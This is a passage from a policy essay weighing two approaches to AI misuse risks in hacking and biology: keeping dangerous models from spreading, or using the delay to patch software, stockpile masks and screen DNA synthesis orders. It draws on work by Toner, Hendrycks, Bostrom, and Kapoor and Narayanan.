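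The developer or its government can withdraw a service at any time, which weakens this reply. A supplier could offer firmer terms. For example, it could promise a vetted hospital or power company several months' notice before cutting it off, unless there is evidence that the customer has misused the model. Anthropic could not have kept such a promise in June, because the order took effect at once. The American government would also have to make the promise, and foreign customers would have to believe it.

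## Preventing spread or preparing for it

Controls on AI models can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months, or perhaps a few years. Some people think governments should extend that delay for as long as the capability remains dangerous. Others expect the capability to spread whatever governments do, and would put most effort into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

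### Securing the chips, the weights and the models

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the first view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They treat rival states and terrorists as separate problems. Rival states, they think, can deter each other, because each could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate the world with AI. They would keep dangerous models from terrorists in three ways:

- Compute security means tracking the most advanced chips. Software built into a chip might help, for instance by disabling it if someone moves it without permission.
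- Information security means protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft and leaks.
- Safeguards apply to the models that people can still use.

Supporters and critics of this strategy agree on much of the argument for it. AI may soon make it far easier to shut down a power grid or build a biological weapon, some groups will try, and one success could kill thousands or even millions of people. Toner accepts all of this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

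Hendrycks and colleagues also believe that attackers have the advantage in both fields. Power companies may leave known flaws unpatched for years, and a virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine. If they are right, giving everyone the same model makes people less safe on balance. Their argument also assumes that governments can keep the capability scarce for as long as it is dangerous, which is the premise Toner rejects.

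### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial, or harmful in ways people could survive. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would have had both the desire and the means to do it.

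Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually invent a "black ball", a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world has changed a great deal by then. One change he considers is policing strict enough to stop almost anyone from breaking the law. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerting an officer to suspicious behaviour. Another change is a global government strong enough to enforce such rules in every country. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that such surveillance could help a tyrant stay in power.

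If a downloadable model were a black ball, the three protections in *Superintelligence Strategy* would be too weak, because a single leaked copy could be enough to devastate civilisation. But the hypothesis justifies extreme measures only against a technology that people could not survive without them. A virus threatens civilisation much less if every nurse already has a good mask and factories can produce a vaccine quickly. So whether AI justifies such extreme policing depends partly on how much preparation can reduce the harm.

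### Why permanent control has to keep growing

Toner objects to indefinite nonproliferation mainly because a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper, so the authorities have to watch more and more people. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling since 1945. At first, inspectors could have watched a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would have become more intrusive and missed more bombs.

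Something like this has already happened with older AI models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a model with more computation than GPT-3. A licensing rule for models at that level would have covered very few developers in 2020 and dozens by 2024, and might one day cover people training models at home.

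Supporters of compute security could reply that watching chips is less intrusive than watching people. Toner thinks watching chips could limit who trains a leading model, which can take hundreds of thousands of chips, but could not stop someone from running a published model on eight chips in a basement.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between recognising that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, or by testing new models more carefully so that they recognise the danger sooner. A warning that comes three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a three-month delay, without restricting anyone.

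Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer preparation, which they call resilience. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that preventing spread relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They point to the early internet, when malicious programs caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded by building better browsers and operating systems, paying those who reported flaws, and installing patches faster, rather than by restricting who could own a computer.

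Several defences can be safer than one, as a hypothetical example shows. If a single control on models stopped 90% of attacks, its failure would leave nothing to stop any of them. Four separate defences that each stop half of the attacks reaching them would together stop about 94%, and if one failed, the other three would still stop 87.5%. This calculation overstates the benefit of resilience because it assumes that the defences fail independently and that every target has all four, whereas real attackers look for targets that have none, such as an unprotected hospital.

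With the same figures, the control and the four defences together would stop more than 99% of attacks. Most people in this debate want some of both. Toner favours limited, targeted delays and is glad that developers keep their newest models private at first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments impose obligations on developers and invest in making attacks harder to carry out. A similar division appears in talks between American and Chinese experts. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan suggests that the two countries agree on common safeguards and share information about people who try to misuse models. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, supports cooperation but would rather strengthen institutions and safeguards than broadly limit who gets AI.

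Toner thinks the public argument is more bitter than it needs to be. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Some are at least as worried about AI systems taking power from humans, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as an exception who really do want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. Her case for adaptation does not extend to AI systems taking power, because people have long experience of criminals getting better tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

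### Patching software before attackers catch up

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. The best evidence comes from hacking, where AISI and others have measured the lag at roughly four to ten months.

To protect a hospital from a flaw in its software, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a patch and install it on the hospital's machines. AI has made finding flaws very fast, but open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing took about two weeks on average to write a patch. That average presumably excludes the many flaws they had yet to patch.

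Installing patches takes longer. A 2024 report by the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that about 8% remained unpatched after a year. Mass attempts to exploit such a flaw typically began within five days. These figures predate the latest AI models, but many of the obstacles to patching have nothing to do with AI. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner that patients need, or may depend on a manufacturer that no longer updates it.

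So five months is plenty of time to protect most users from a single flaw in well-maintained software. It may not be enough when flaws arrive faster than people can deal with them. A volunteer team that receives 100 reports and can patch ten a month will still have 50 left after five months. If AI helps it work twice as fast, the team could finish in five months, provided no new reports arrive.

Patching also creates a danger, because attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Once a patch is public, everyone who uses the software has days rather than months to install it safely. A rush of patches during the buffer protects careful organisations, but it may temporarily increase the risk to those that are slow to install them.

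Slow organisations need protection that does not depend on knowing about each flaw. A hospital can keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, separate its scanners from the internet, and practise working on paper. Bernardi and colleagues would call the backups a remedy, because they reduce the damage from a successful attack. They distinguish remedies from defence, which makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, and avoidance, which discourages or prevents the attempt.

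Kapoor and Narayanan consider Project Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants insufficient. They want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which cannot afford to do it themselves. The American government reduced its support for cyberdefence in 2025, when its cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff and stopped funding a centre that had helped state and local governments deal with attacks.

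Some critics conclude that restricting access makes the problem worse. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that a model like Mythos could quickly make existing defences inadequate, but calls the current restrictions "excessive and likely counterproductive" in the long run. This objection is fair for a hospital that needs the model to test its own systems, but less convincing for one that already has a list of flaws and nobody to fix them.

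### Vaccines and protective equipment

Amodei argues on Anthropic's website that biological defence takes years. He relies on the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for COVID vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

The history of COVID vaccines mostly supports him. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The United States did not authorise a vaccine until December, 11 months later. It took until about the end of 2021 for half the world's people to receive two doses. Most of that time went on trials, manufacturing and delivery. AI might shorten the design stage further, but that would save only days.

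Governments can use a lag between AI models to prepare for vaccine development by building factories, testing vaccines against whole families of viruses, and arranging in advance how they will run trials. But a vaccine, unlike a patch, can't be made during the lag if nobody has seen the virus yet. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, aims to have one ready for initial use within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even if it succeeds, a contagious virus could infect a great many people in that time.

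Masks and other protective equipment are the best answer to Amodei, because a good mask works against any airborne virus and people can store it before an outbreak. A government could buy a large stock in a few months if factories had spare capacity. Masks could keep nurses, power station staff and food suppliers at work until a vaccine arrived, though they would not stop a pandemic on their own.

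There is no good estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known viruses. If open-weight models trailed by ten months, the longest of the estimates for hacking, that buffer ended in early 2026. It may have begun later than Toner thought, since the models of mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial. But Amodei expects that biological risks may soon follow those from hacking, and thinks early policy is at least a year behind the technology.

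### Controlling what an attacker still needs

In a RAND study, Sytsma expects controls on AI to delay its spread for only a limited time, and advises governments to use that time to control the inputs needed to turn a capability into harm. A terrorist with a downloaded model still needs biological material, equipment and somewhere to work. These may remain scarce and possible to control long after the model is widely available.

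Synthetic DNA is the best-known example. A scientist sends a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. The company can screen the order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Screening is much better targeted than restricting a general AI model, because few legitimate scientists need DNA from a deadly virus and nearly everyone else can order as before.

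People have known about the danger since at least 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a series of reactive steps. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software that companies could choose to use. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework for laboratories with federal funding. A presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it, and ASPR's official page for the old rules, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, told readers to wait for new ones.

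The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), report orders that raise concern, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New ones must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for working offline. NIST will test the screening systems. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

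This improves on the earlier system, in which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. But the policy does not cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money, and suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"), reports further objections from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker might split an order among suppliers so that none saw anything suspicious. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules do not apply to machines laboratories already own, and that there are other ways to modify a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

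AI may also help attackers get past screening. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that systems that compare orders with a list of known threats will miss more AI-designed threats over time. Benchtop machines could also move DNA production from a few companies into many laboratories, much as cheap chips spread computing. Toner's objection to controlling models therefore applies to downstream inputs too, although controls on DNA would probably weaken more slowly because it is a physical product that someone has to make.

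Screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June whose signers include leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, even though Anthropic and Microsoft took different sides over open weights a month later. Members of both parties have introduced screening bills in Congress. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every gene synthesis company that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and simulated attacks to check that the screening works. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

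Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that a law for the whole American market might lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

The 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, give a sense of how much work remains. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if it meets the first goal, up to a fifth of suppliers could still skip the checks, so it also wants to keep attackers from finding out which ones do.

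Other physical controls are less developed. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States still detects outbreaks too late. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, since those would also help in a natural pandemic.

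The table compares the times in these examples with a lag of five months, which is an assumption for biology.

| Preparation | Time it took or will take | Fits within five months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a serious open-source flaw | About two weeks on average | Yes, unless reports pile up |
| Installing patches for flaws under attack | About 55 days for half, more than a year for the slowest 8% | For most |
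| Authorising a COVID vaccine in the United States | 11 months from the genome | No |
| Giving two doses to half the world | About two years from the genome | No |
| Replacing the American DNA screening rules | 29 months from the order to full force in October 2027 | No |

Unlike the vaccine, the DNA rules needed no scientific discovery, so officials could have finished them much sooner.

Sytsma's advice is harder to apply to hacking, because an attacker with a capable model needs little more than a computer and a connection to the target. Criminals who want a ransom also need a way to collect it, so governments can make payments easier to trace. That would not stop someone who only wanted to shut down a hospital. Most of the preparation against hacking has to happen at the target.

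### Who answers if nobody uses the time

A government can reasonably restrict an AI model to give defenders time to prepare. Honest users accept the restriction because the government has told them that this preparation will happen. If years pass and defenders are no better prepared, those users have a complaint even if the model is still dangerous, just as drivers would if a city closed an unsafe bridge for repairs and had repaired nothing three years later.

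If a dangerous AI tool spreads and someone uses it in an attack, the attacker is the most to blame. The government shares responsibility, particularly if secret tests gave it a clearer warning than anyone else had. So does a software company that had early access to a powerful model and didn't fix serious flaws in its own software. A hospital that didn't install a free patch is also partly responsible, but much less so if it had no staff to install it or never received a warning.

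A developer that publishes dangerous weights after five months cannot justify it just by saying that everyone had time to prepare, because it can check whether they did. If most hospitals are still exposed to attacks that its model makes easy, the harm is as foreseeable as it was on the first day.

Governments have failed to use such time before. The US government gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them. When COVID arrived 11 years later, the stockpile held roughly 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

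Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments favor restriction over preparation. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, and the burden falls on a company that many people already blame for the danger. For preparation, Congress must provide money, several agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local governments must do dull work for years, yet voters don't notice when it succeeds. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fix ordinary policymaking than rely on emergency powers, but their explanation also gives reason to doubt that preparations will be ready in time.

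Clearer legal duties might help. In November 2026 a White House task force made recommendations on liability for AI-related cyberattacks, according to a brief notice from Newsroom America. Current duties are stricter for laboratories than for the government. A laboratory that buys DNA from the wrong supplier can lose five years of funding, but the officials who delivered the screening policy 15 months late faced no comparable penalty, and NIST must do its part only if money is available. A rule that made officials show progress before extending a restriction would work best with specific measures, such as how many hospitals had installed patches and how many masks the government had bought.
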